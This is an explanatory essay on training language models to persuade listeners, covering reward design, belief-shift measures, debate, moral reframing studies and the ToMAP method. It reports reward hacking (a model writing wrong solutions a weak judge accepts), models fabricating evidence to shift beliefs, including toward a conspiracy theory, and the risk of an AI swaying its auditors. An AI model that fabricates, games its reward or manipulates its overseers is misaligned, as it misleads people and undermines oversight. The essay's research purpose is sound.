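# Training language models to argue persuasively with audiences who can rebut them

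## What it means to train a model to argue

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can attempt it in a text chat much as a person would, by taking a position, offering reasons, and answering replies. Some researchers now train models directly to persuade. Other developers may do so indirectly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that companies train their models to negotiate and to run businesses, which requires persuasion even if no one lists it as a goal.

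The persuader is the model that argues. An experimenter or a paying customer assigns it a position, and it argues for that position whatever a neutral reading of the evidence would favour. The listener is the person or model whose mind the persuader tries to change, and several listeners make an audience. A judge, who may also be a person or a model, hears an argument or a debate and decides which answer is right. An observer can check whether a judge's verdict on a mathematics problem is correct, but there is usually no such check for a listener's new opinion about tax policy. Much of the difficulty in training persuaders comes from this lack of a check.

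### Imitation, then reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they adjust its weights (the numerical strengths of the connections in its network) until it predicts each next word, or fragment of a word, well across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but converses badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pre-trained, completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

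That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the model to reproduce them word by word. For a persuader, the examples might be transcripts of a good advocate talking with a doubter. The model learns the form of such conversations, including how long a reply runs and when to concede a point. But the procedure does not measure whether an argument persuaded anyone.

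In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, each of which receives a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert stresses that RL scores the whole response, whereas imitation through fine-tuning works on one word at a time, and that RL gives the model information about what to avoid as well as what to do. The model can also find ways of scoring well that no human example contained.

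The number has to come from somewhere, and there are three usual sources.

- **People.** Human raters compare two responses and pick the better one. Since raters are slow and training needs a great many scores, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices and let it score everything else.
- **A judge model.** Another language model reads the output and returns a verdict. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), a team at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their judge voted eight times on each solution. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75.
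- **An answer key.** A program compares the final answer with a stored correct one and pays 1 or 0. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this as the method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and computer code.

Persuasion fits the third source poorly, because there is no answer key for a question like whether people should exercise in the morning or in the evening. A trainer can instead use the listener's own report of how far their opinion moved. Because RL requires many conversations, the listener is often simulated by a language model that plays the person and states a belief after each message.

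### Belief shift

The standard measure is the belief shift, which is the listener's stated belief in a claim after the conversation minus their stated belief before it. Wei and colleagues write it as μ_T − μ_0, where μ_0 is the initial belief and μ_T is the belief after T rounds. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, while studies with people mostly use 0 to 100.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. One participant wondered whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated their confidence in the theory at 49. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that it was true, and confidence rose to 99, a belief shift of 99 − 49 = +50. In a second conversation the model rebutted the false claims from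 the first, and confidence dropped to 10, a shift of 10 − 99 = −89. A negative shift counts as success when the model argues against a claim. This participant was far from typical. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, confidence rose by 11.9 points on average, and when it argued against one, confidence fell by 12.9.

Opinions can also drift for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as answering the same question twice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore compared their participants with a control group who chatted with a model about a neutral topic, and counted only the difference between the groups as the persuader's effect. Costello and colleagues omitted such a group because earlier studies of the same design had found almost no change in it. Measuring belief only before and after a conversation also misses how it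 changes in between. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that most persuasion studies rely on those two measurements, whereas they use a platform that measures belief repeatedly during the conversation.

The larger problem is that a change in a participant's rating doesn't show whether the evidence was sound, and more frequent readings would not fix that. GPT-4o moved the participant from 49 to 99 with evidence it had made up, and the same shift produced by sound evidence would also be recorded as +50.

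### Debate and consultancy

A model can try to persuade a judge in a debate or a consultancy. In a debate, the model argues for an answer, and a second model, whose reward depends on finding objections, argues against that answer before the judge decides. In a consultancy, the model argues for an answer unopposed, so the judge has to think of any objections alone.

An ordinary chat between persuader and listener is closer to the consultancy. The listener can reply, which is an advantage, but no one else challenges the persuader's claims.

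### Reward hacking

A reward stands in for something its designers care about, but it may not measure that thing accurately. Lambert calls the reward signal in training on human preferences "at best a proxy objective". A model is reward hacking when it earns the reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward hacking as finding flaws in a reward or a task description, then taking shortcuts that raise the score without completing the task.

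In the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues, a single model wrote solutions and a weaker model judged them. The reward rose throughout training, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. The researchers could see this only because they had an answer key, which they kept out of that training and used only to measure accuracy.

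Several different failures go by this name, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against combining them into a single rate. A model may exploit errors in a learned reward or a judge. It may satisfy only the particular test cases that a grader runs, for example by writing a program that passes the visible checks and breaks on everything else. It may also tamper with the software that runs the tests, or neglect whatever nobody measures.

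Two of these matter most for persuaders, and they need different fixes. The first is exploiting a quirk in a simulated listener, such as a phrase that raises its stated belief but wouldn't persuade a person. This is an error in the reward, and a more realistic listener would remove it. The second is fabrication. A made-up statistic persuades real people too, so the reward can measure belief change accurately and still encourage dishonesty, because it doesn't measure honesty. A more realistic listener wouldn't fix this. If anything, it would reward fabrication more reliably, because it would respond to invented evidence as people do.

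A model can learn to persuade even if its developer didn't intend it to. The 2025 survey of reward models cites work in which training on human feedback made models better at getting evaluators to accept incorrect responses. The evaluators rewarded answers that seemed right to them, and a model can learn to produce such answers without becoming more accurate.

### Why anyone would do it

Correcting false beliefs is the use with the most direct evidence behind it. DebunkBot, a chatbot built by researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, asks a person what he believes and why, then argues against those reasons. New Atlas's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes its use with people who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations averaging under seven minutes lowered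 their confidence in the theories by about seven points out of 100, relative to a control group. A sheet of cited facts had a fifth to a seventh of that effect, perhaps because a sheet cannot respond to a particular reader's reasons for doubting it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the bot's rational, evidence-focused approach, though people can be wrong about what persuaded them.

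Public health is a similar case. Costello and colleagues mention earlier work in which models addressed vaccine scepticism, and Wei and colleagues mention models that encourage people to take up wellness programmes. Teaching is similar too, since a student who can recite the right answer may still believe the wrong one, and a tutor has to argue against that belief to change it. DebunkBot did some of this when facts were scarce. It pressed people to examine their own reasoning and told them when the evidence was too thin to support a conclusion.

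Wei and colleagues also list negotiation and fundraising, which are less comfortable examples. A vaccine sceptic who changes his mind gains a true belief, but in a price negotiation the gain goes to whoever deployed the persuader, and may come at the listener's expense.

The remaining reason is to help supervise AI itself. Developers may soon need to evaluate systems that know more than their evaluators do, and Kenton and colleagues expect that an older, weaker model will often supply the reward for training a newer one. A judge who could never find the flaw in a long proof alone may still recognise it once someone points it out and explains it. Debate is based on this idea, including when it is used as a training method. For this purpose, a model that persuades the judge succeeds only if the judge ends up right.

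### Why the same training is a hazard

Costello and colleagues call persuasive capacity "dual-use", and their results support the term. On average, the same model, working in the same way, moved people about as far toward conspiracy theories as away from them, so an operator who wants to mislead people only has to change the model's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that current models out-persuade expert humans in text conversation, list the likely uses: disinformation, scams, and coercive campaigns tailored to individuals, all of which used to require large numbers of human workers. They add that an AI system with aims its developers did not intend could sway the people who audit it. That risk conflicts with the hope of using persuaders for oversight, because the ability to make a weaker judge see a real flaw is very close to the ability to convince the judge of a flaw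 that doesn't exist.

The training can also make a model less honest, even when no one involved means harm. When Wei and colleagues rewarded models only for shifting beliefs, fabrications per conversation rose more than fourfold.

How much of this happens outside experiments is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, describes the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that the effects seen in studies do not carry over to real life. He is right that the gap needs explaining, but part of the explanation may be that nobody measures people's views before and after these conversations outside a study. Study participants have also agreed to sit through the conversation. DebunkBot's developers regard getting people to talk to it at all as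 the main obstacle, and a propagandist's chatbot would face the same one. Low uptake limits the harm for now, but it does not change what the training does to the model.

### The questions that follow

Getting the benefits without the hazard requires settling three questions, the first of which is what premises to argue from. An argument won't persuade a listener who rejects its premises, so a persuader needs accepted premises, meaning statements the listener already believes or has granted in the conversation. This creates a problem when the listener rejects a true premise but accepts a false one that would persuade him.

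An audience that can reply may attack a premise, the step from the premises to the conclusion, or the conclusion itself. A model trained only on listeners who never object gets no practice answering these rebuttals. Real listeners may not provide much practice either. In studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, a language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something whose position they thought was fixed. A large change in belief can therefore come from a strong argument or from a listener who didn't try to rebut a weak one.

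Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. It would be hard to tell from the conversation alone whether the participant who went from 49 to 99 was persuaded or manipulated. The participant read what looked like evidence, responded to it and drew a conclusion, as a reasonable person does when the evidence is real.

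## Arguing from premises the listener accepts

Accepted premises save a persuader work, because any premise the listener doubts needs an argument of its own before it can support the conclusion.

Suppose a speaker wants to persuade a listener of a conclusion the listener doesn't yet accept. She argues from accepted premises if the listener already accepts every premise she uses. Her argument is also sincere if she believes all of those premises herself. A language model's beliefs are harder to identify than a person's, but an experimenter can count as its beliefs the statements it affirms when nobody has assigned it a side.

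A listener can accept the premises in C without yet accepting q, because people don't work out everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone can know what a flood costs and how often floods come without having divided one number by the other. C also grows during a conversation. A listener who has never heard what the last flood cost may accept the figure once he sees the council's repair bills, because he already trusts the council's accounts.

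Arguing from premises the listener accepts is different from flattering him. Praising his good sense about money may make him friendlier, but it gives him no reason to build anything. It is also different from changing one's position to suit him, because the speaker keeps q fixed and looks for another route to it. A speaker begs the question when she relies on a premise that nobody would grant without already accepting q, so such a premise cannot be in C while q is still outside it.

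### The flood barrier

Suppose a town could build a flood barrier for £3 million. Without it, a flood costing £10 million hits the town once every 20 years on average. The listener dislikes new taxes and opposes the barrier, but he accepts that the town should pay for prevention when it saves money.

A persuader could tell him that the town has a duty to its poorer residents, who live by the river. If he does not accept that duty, the argument stops there. Or it could start from his own principle and do the arithmetic:

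- Expected loss per year: £10m ÷ 20 = £0.5m
- Years of avoided losses that equal the cost: £3m ÷ £0.5m = 6

If the barrier lasts much longer than six years, it saves money on average, and the listener's own principle implies that the town should build it.

The arithmetic holds only if the barrier stops the flood completely and costs nothing to maintain. The six years are also an average. If each year carries a separate one-in-20 chance of a flood, the chance of no flood in the first six years is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. So a persuader that promises the town its money back in six years overstates a good case.

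Even when a listener accepts every premise of an argument, he can accept other statements that count against its conclusion. Here, his dislike of taxes still counts against the barrier. The persuader also has to use the listener's principle in the sense he meant. If he was thinking of savings to taxpayers, and householders bear most of the flood damage, then the persuader is using his words to state a different premise.

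### From Aristotle to Rawls

Aristotle's *Topics* describes arguments that start from *endoxa*, or reputable opinions, meaning those that seem true to everyone, to most people or to the wise. In the contests it discusses, a questioner must get the answerer to grant each premise. His *Rhetoric* deals with speeches, where the audience cannot answer point by point. The main instrument there is the enthymeme, an argument that is often short because the hearers supply part of it. In Aristotle's example, a speaker who wants to show that the athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown for a prize need only say that he won at Olympia, because everyone knows that Olympic victors receive a crown. The listener supplies the unstated premise from what he already accepts, but he may do so without examining it.

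Reputable opinions belong to a whole community, but a persuader needs to know what a particular listener has granted. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each party to a dialogue a commitment store, a running list of the statements that party may be held to. In one of his systems, a statement goes into the speaker's store when she makes it, and into the hearer's store unless he denies it, declines to commit himself or asks why. Either party can withdraw a commitment later. The store doesn't have to match anyone's real beliefs, so anyone with a transcript can check what the listener granted. But because silence counts as agreement, a polite or tired listener can become committed to statements he doesn't believe, and an argument built on them may not change his opinion.

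Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), classify dialogues by purpose. A persuasion dialogue begins with a conflict of opinion, and each party tries to derive its thesis from the other's commitments. A negotiation begins with a conflict of interests and aims at a deal. A listener who drops his opposition to the barrier in return for cheaper parking has negotiated, and may still think the barrier is just as wasteful. Walton and Krabbe also distinguish assertions, which a party must defend if challenged, from concessions, which it accepts for the sake of argument. A persuader that treats a concession as a belief will overestimate how much the listener's view will change.

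*The New Rhetoric* (1958), by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, holds that persuasion depends on premises, values and hierarchies of importance that the audience already accepts as legitimate, according to the summary in Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh's *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026). Two listeners may both care about thrift and safety and still disagree about the barrier, because they rank the two differently. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also contrast a particular audience with the universal audience, which is the speaker's idea of all reasonable people. If a persuader tailors an argument to one listener and would be embarrassed for its other listeners to hear it, the argument probably relies on something that the universal audience would reject.

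In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the American political philosopher John Rawls considered how citizens with different religious and moral doctrines can justify basic political principles to one another. One method he allows is reasoning from conjecture, in which a speaker argues from what she takes to be another person's doctrine, though she does not share it, and tries to show him that he can accept a reasonable political conception on his own terms. Rawls requires her to say openly that she does not assert these premises and to explain why she is using them.

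### When the speaker does not share the premise

C and K can differ in several ways. Rawls's condition covers one, and the simplest of the others is a factual error. Suppose the listener believes that floods come every five years. The expected loss would then be £2 million a year, and the barrier would pay for itself in eighteen months. A persuader that knows the records could use his mistake, but it would be arguing from a premise outside K. Correcting him would weaken its case only a little, because the barrier is still worth building at the true rate of one flood in 20 years. If the true rate were one in 100 years, the barrier would take 30 years to pay for itself, and the persuader would be relying mostly on his error. A sincere persuader could also believe the five-year figure if it had misread the records.

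The premise may instead be a value. Suppose the listener thinks the town should pay for prevention that saves money, while the speaker thinks only danger to life justifies spending on flood defences. She could tell him, "I don't share your principle, but you hold it, and it supports the barrier." She is then asserting that if the town should pay for prevention that saves money, it should pay for this barrier. She believes this conditional, so it belongs to K, and the listener can check it himself.

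If she hides her disbelief and says "as we both know", the sum is the same but the listener now has a false belief about her. This can affect his judgement, because someone who seems to share his view of public money looks like a safer adviser. Whether this is manipulation depends on a definition given later. Hiding disbelief matters less when the listener knows that the speaker is arguing for an assigned position, as a barrister does in court, because he then has little reason to take her premises as her own opinions. Chrisman argues in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* that sincerity of expression is valuable but that political debate also needs a second ideal, which he calls discursive integrity. The barrister shows why one might want both, since the court expects her not to misstate the evidence even though nobody expects her to believe everything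 she argues.

Finally, the listener's own premises may conflict. Suppose he accepts that the town should pay for prevention that saves money, and also that it should never raise taxes. If the town can only fund the barrier by raising taxes, he can't act on both. A persuader can derive support for the barrier from the first principle, and an opponent can derive its rejection from the second, so showing that q follows from C establishes very little. Hamblin's system lets one party ask the other to resolve such a contradiction by withdrawing one of the two commitments. A persuader that skips this step may still shift the listener's belief, but the next person to mention taxes can undo the shift.

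### Whether to use premises one rejects

People who disagree deeply may share few premises that bear on the question. If C ∩ K contains no useful premises, a speaker who uses only premises she believes must first convert the listener to her own values, which is slower and arguably more presumptuous than arguing from his. If she argues from his premises, she leaves his values alone and questions whether he has applied them correctly. Even if her argument doesn't establish q, it may show him that two of his opinions conflict, which he would probably want to know.

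John Locke made the basic objection in the seventeenth century. He used the name *ad hominem* for pressing someone with the consequences of his own principles, and he observed that showing a man he is wrong does not show that his critic is right. A false premise does not support a conclusion, however firmly the listener believes the premise. Using the premise may also strengthen the listener's belief in it. Someone who believes that only natural substances are safe might agree to a vaccine if told that vaccines work by imitating nature, and then refuse the next medicine with more confidence.

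The speaker may also misjudge what the listener's beliefs imply. Schwartzman, a legal philosopher who defends Rawls's method, considers this problem as part of the objection that an outsider lacks the authority to interpret someone else's doctrine. He also considers the objections that such reasoning is insincere and that it is a kind of cultural imperialism. The objection about authority seems to me the most practical worry for a persuader that barely knows its listener.

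People are divided on whether to argue from their audience's values. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked 249 American liberals to choose between a message based on liberal values and one based on conservative values to persuade an imagined conservative group to support environmental protection. Most (73%) chose the conservative message, mostly because they expected it to work. Those who refused it tended to cite needing to be true to their own beliefs. Whichever message they chose, participants on average felt more integrity about the liberal one.

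A persuader that discloses that it doesn't share a premise isn't being insincere, but it may still reinforce a listener's error. This risk is greatest with false factual claims, so the persuader should correct those even when they help its case. It can fairly argue from values it doesn't share if it says so. A model that talks to thousands of people has a further reason to be open, because it may argue from thrift with one listener and from compassion with the next. If it claims each listener's ranking of values as its own, most of those claims will be false.

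### Experiments on moral reframing

Psychologists have tested a version of this idea called moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the moral values of the people who oppose it. Most of the experiments use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness more than conservatives do, and the other three less.

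The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer first asked liberals to write arguments for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and conservatives to write arguments for making English the official language that would persuade liberals. Fewer than 10% appealed to their opponents' values unprompted, as Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla note. Over 70% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives appealed to their own.

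Feinberg and Willer then ran four experiments, each with 258 to 306 participants, who read a short article and rated their support for a policy on a five-point scale.

| Policy | Readers | Reframed article | Comparison article | Difference in support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Purity | Fairness | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness | Loyalty and authority | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
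| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Fairness | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | History of skiing | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| English as official language | Liberals | Fairness | History of neckties | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

All the differences favour the reframed article, but several intervals nearly reach zero. The "conservatives" are also more moderate than the word suggests, because the estimates apply to readers one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. In the health care experiment, that was about 4.7 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant moderate.

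The articles differed in how much reasoning they contained. The military article argued that service helps disadvantaged people escape poverty, and liberals who read it became more likely to see the armed forces as promoting fairness, which is how an argument from an accepted premise should work. The purity article on health care warned that a lack of insurance leaves more Americans unclean, infected and diseased. It may have persuaded readers through disgust. Feinberg and Willer suggest that moral arguments may escape close scrutiny.

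Matching messages to people's motives, including their values, makes them more persuasive on average. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) combined 702 experiments on such matching and found an average correlation of 0.20, so matching accounted for about 4% of the variation in outcomes. Part of this effect may reflect harm done by the comparison message. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) points out that studies often confuse the benefit of a matched message with the harm of a mismatched one, and its two experiments showed that a mismatched message can reduce persuasion. Reframing still had an effect when compared with the neutral articles on skiing and neckties, which guard against this confusion.

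Attempts to replicate the results on environmental issues have had little success. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, gave 705 American adults either a message based on loyalty, authority or purity, or a plain message with no moral appeal. None of the moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in their intentions to conserve. On a seven-point scale, each step towards conservatism lowered intentions by 0.15 points with the plain message. The moral messages changed that slope by between −0.06 and +0.03, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The study was preregistered and had a larger sample than any of Feinberg and Willer's experiments.

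Their messages were only a few sentences long, though, and one was an appeal to protect nature "as a sign of loyalty to our country". A reader who values loyalty could reasonably question how recycling shows it. The message included a value from C but no reason connecting it to the conclusion, so the experiment tested the effect of moral vocabulary more than that of moral argument.

That explanation may not cover every failure. Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, reported that appeals to patriotism and similar values narrowed the political divide on conservation. Kim and colleagues mention an unpublished 2018 attempt by Crawford that failed to reproduce the main findings of one of the Wolsko experiments. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, ran two preregistered studies and found that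 conservative framing did not bridge the divide in either attitudes or intentions. The early results look unreliable, at least on this topic.

Most of these experiments guessed people's values from their politics. Feinberg and Willer's experiment on official English also measured how strongly each reader endorsed fairness. The fairness article raised support by 0.48 points among strong endorsers and had no detectable effect among weak ones. But everyone who read the article got the same text. Kalla and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, came closer to what a persuader in a chat would do. In their field experiment involving 1,034 voters, 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England talked with voters about abortion, listened for each voter's moral values and fitted their appeals to them. The conversations had large effects on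 voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed voters' views on policy. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations about abortion had found no effect on attitudes, but the two studies may have differed in other ways, so the contrast can't show that the tailoring was responsible.

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh studied arguments in which the listener could answer back. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. The researchers had a language model rate which of 19 basic values each comment expressed. Commenters who earned a delta tended to start closer to the poster's values, and the values the two sides expressed also became more aligned during successful conversations. This is a correlation, and a poster who is already changing their mind may begin to echo the commenter. But the successful commenters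 stayed close to the values they expressed elsewhere on the forum, which is consistent with people persuading from values they share with the listener more than from premises they adopt for the argument.

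## Training a model to find and use the listener's premises

To fit its argument to a listener, a program needs an estimate of C, the premises the listener accepts, and a way to make its next argument depend on that estimate. Researchers have based the estimate on people's self-reported opinions, on the conversation so far, and on a language model's guesses about what people on the other side think.

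### Opinions, morals and concerns

The simplest record of a listener's premises is a list of his opinions. Alshomary, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims*, described each person by his stances on up to 48 "big issues", such as abortion and the minimum wage, which users of the website debate.org state on their profiles. One of their systems turned each stance into a list of typical words and used the combined lists to steer GPT-2, an early language model, as it wrote a claim on a new topic. If the topic was whaling and the person favoured environmental protection, the lists pushed the model towards words like "cruel". Excluding cases where the encoding of beliefs had failed, annotators correctly inferred the person's stance on a big issue from the claims 45% of the time and got it wrong 26% of the time. The system was designed to write claims the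 person might make himself, and the researchers didn't test whether those claims would persuade him.

A year later, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Debater*, did test arguments on an audience, though a tiny one. They adapted Project Debater, IBM's argument-writing system, to keep only sentences that expressed chosen moral concerns. Three liberals and three conservatives then ranked its arguments on ten topics from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). Arguments from care and fairness had a mean rank of 1.72, against 2.08 for arguments with no moral filter and 2.20 for arguments from loyalty, authority and purity. The conservatives put the three in the same order, although moral foundations theory suggests that loyalty, authority and purity should do better with them. Six readers are too few to settle much, but the result doesn't support guessing a listener's values from his politics.

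Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, modelled a listener during a conversation. Their program stores arguments as a graph, with an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacks. It also estimates which arguments the listener believes and which concerns matter to him. In one of their examples, a student won't join a programme to give up smoking and doesn't say why. He may expect to lose too much weight or to gain too much, and a health adviser has to guess which before she can answer him. Concerns become relevant when the beliefs aren't in doubt. A passer-by may believe that a hospital funds both cancer research and hearing equipment, but if he is a professor, a fundraiser might guess that he cares more about the research.

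The program chooses its next move by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible continuations of the dialogue, predicts the listener's replies from its model of him, and picks the move that tends to turn out best. In a study with people, it was more persuasive than a version that ignored beliefs and concerns. It could use only the arguments already in its graph, a limit that language models have since removed. Like the builders of later systems, Hadoux and colleagues modelled how a listener is likely to respond and set aside the question of when an argument ought to persuade him.

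### How ToMAP represents a listener

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to other people and to predict or explain their behaviour from them. *ToMAP* (Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader; Han, Liu and You, 2026) adds a rough substitute for this ability to a language model and trains the model by RL to use it. The persuader is a small model with 3 billion weights. During training, the listener is another model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose prompt makes it disagree at first.

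The first addition, the counterclaim predictor, is only a prompt. It tells the persuader to list ten reasons, strongest first, why someone would support the opposite of its assigned claim. ToMAP keeps three of them. For the claim that the town should build the flood barrier, the three might be that taxes would rise, that serious floods are rare and that insurance covers most of the damage.

The second addition, the attitude predictor, estimates how much the listener currently agrees with each of those counterclaims. A text encoder turns the conversation and the counterclaim each into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures what the text is about. A small classifier takes both vectors and predicts one of five answers, from "disagree" to "agree". To train the classifier, Han and colleagues took conversations from an ordinary RL run, asked the listener what it thought of each counterclaim,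 and used about 25,000 of its answers as examples. On a test set with equal numbers of each answer, the classifier was right 59.6% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-4o, given the same conversations, scored 39.7%.

The counterclaims and the predicted attitudes then go into the persuader's prompt. In an example about the American vice presidency, the prompt includes the claim that the vice president is first in line to succeed the president, along with the listener's predicted agreement, 7 out of 8. The persuader writes a plan, then an argument of at most 200 tokens (words or fragments of words). The listener sees only the argument.

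### Scoring a turn

After each reply, the listener rates its agreement with the claim and, separately, with the opposite claim. Each rating runs from 0 to 4. If *a* is its agreement with the claim and *b* its agreement with the opposite, its balanced agreement score is

S = 0.5 + (a − b) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. The second rating is there because language models are inconsistent and will sometimes agree with a statement and its contrary. A listener that agreed fully with both would score 0.5, the same as one that was neutral about both.

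The reward for a turn depends on how much S changed relative to how much it could have changed. The formula divides a rise in agreement by the distance that remained to full agreement, and a fall by the agreement there was to lose.

Suppose the listener partly disagrees that the town should build the barrier (a = 1) and partly agrees that it should not (b = 3).

- Score before the turn: 0.5 + (1 − 3)/8 = 0.25
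- The persuader sets out the cost of floods, and the listener becomes neutral about both claims: 0.5 + (2 − 2)/8 = 0.5
- Reward: (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.33

A second rise of the same size, from 0.5 to 0.75, would earn 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. Han and colleagues justify the difference by saying that agreement is harder to raise when it is already high.

Four smaller reward terms, each weighted at a tenth, encourage the right output format and discourage arguments that run too long or repeat earlier ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL method, adjusts the model's weights. It maximises the expected reward minus a small penalty for moving away from the original model's choice of words, which keeps the persuader from drifting into strange language. Training took roughly 22 hours on five graphics processors (200 steps of about 400 seconds each), so a small laboratory could afford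 it.

The researchers found it hard to optimise whole conversations, so they score each turn by the change in agreement right after it. The persuader therefore gets no credit for asking a question that changes nobody's mind but uncovers a premise it could use two turns later.

### What the extra information added

Han and colleagues tested their persuaders on claims from three collections: 450 from ChangeMyView, 400 from args.me, which gathers arguments from debate websites, and 75 from a set that Anthropic built to measure persuasiveness. The persuaders argued with the listener used in training and with two that were not, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. Each side spoke three times. "Plain RL" below means the same training without the counterclaims and attitudes. The figures are belief shifts in points out of 100, averaged over the three collections.

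| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (training listener) | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, no persuasion training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, plain RL | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no persuasion training | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, plain RL | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 24.3 |
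| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.9 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 17.3 |

ToMAP beat plain RL in 13 of the 18 combinations of base model, listener and collection. Its average advantage was about 20% for the Qwen persuader and 12% for the Llama one, both less than the 26% stated in the paper's text. Plain RL did better in the other five combinations. With the Qwen persuader, it won against the Llama listener on all three collections. With the Llama persuader, it won against the Llama listener on ChangeMyView and against Phi-4 on args.me.

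With Phi-4 as the listener, the Qwen persuader was less persuasive after plain RL than before training on all three collections, and after ToMAP it was only about as persuasive as before training. Training that works on one simulated listener may therefore not work on another, let alone on a person. The Qwen persuader's results against two larger listeners were also uneven. ToMAP averaged 12.1 points against Qwen3-Next-80B, compared with 7.7 for plain RL, but the two were nearly equal against GPT-4o-mini, at 10.8 and 10.9.

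The 3-billion-weight model kept up with DeepSeek-R1, an impressive result given that DeepSeek-R1 is more than 200 times its size. But the larger models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had no training in persuasion, and all of them except Llama 3.1 70B did better than the ToMAP-trained Qwen persuader when Phi-4 was the listener. The typical listener also wasn't convinced by the end, since in the ChangeMyView conversations the ToMAP-trained Qwen persuader raised Qwen2.5-7B's average agreement by 23 points from 25 out of 100, to just short of neutral.

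The extra information did help the persuader that had trained with it. Removing it from the prompt at test time cut the belief shift against the training listener from 19.2 to 14.5, almost exactly the plain RL figure. Among models without that training, GPT-4o gained about 1.5 points from the same information, while the base Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 got very slightly worse.

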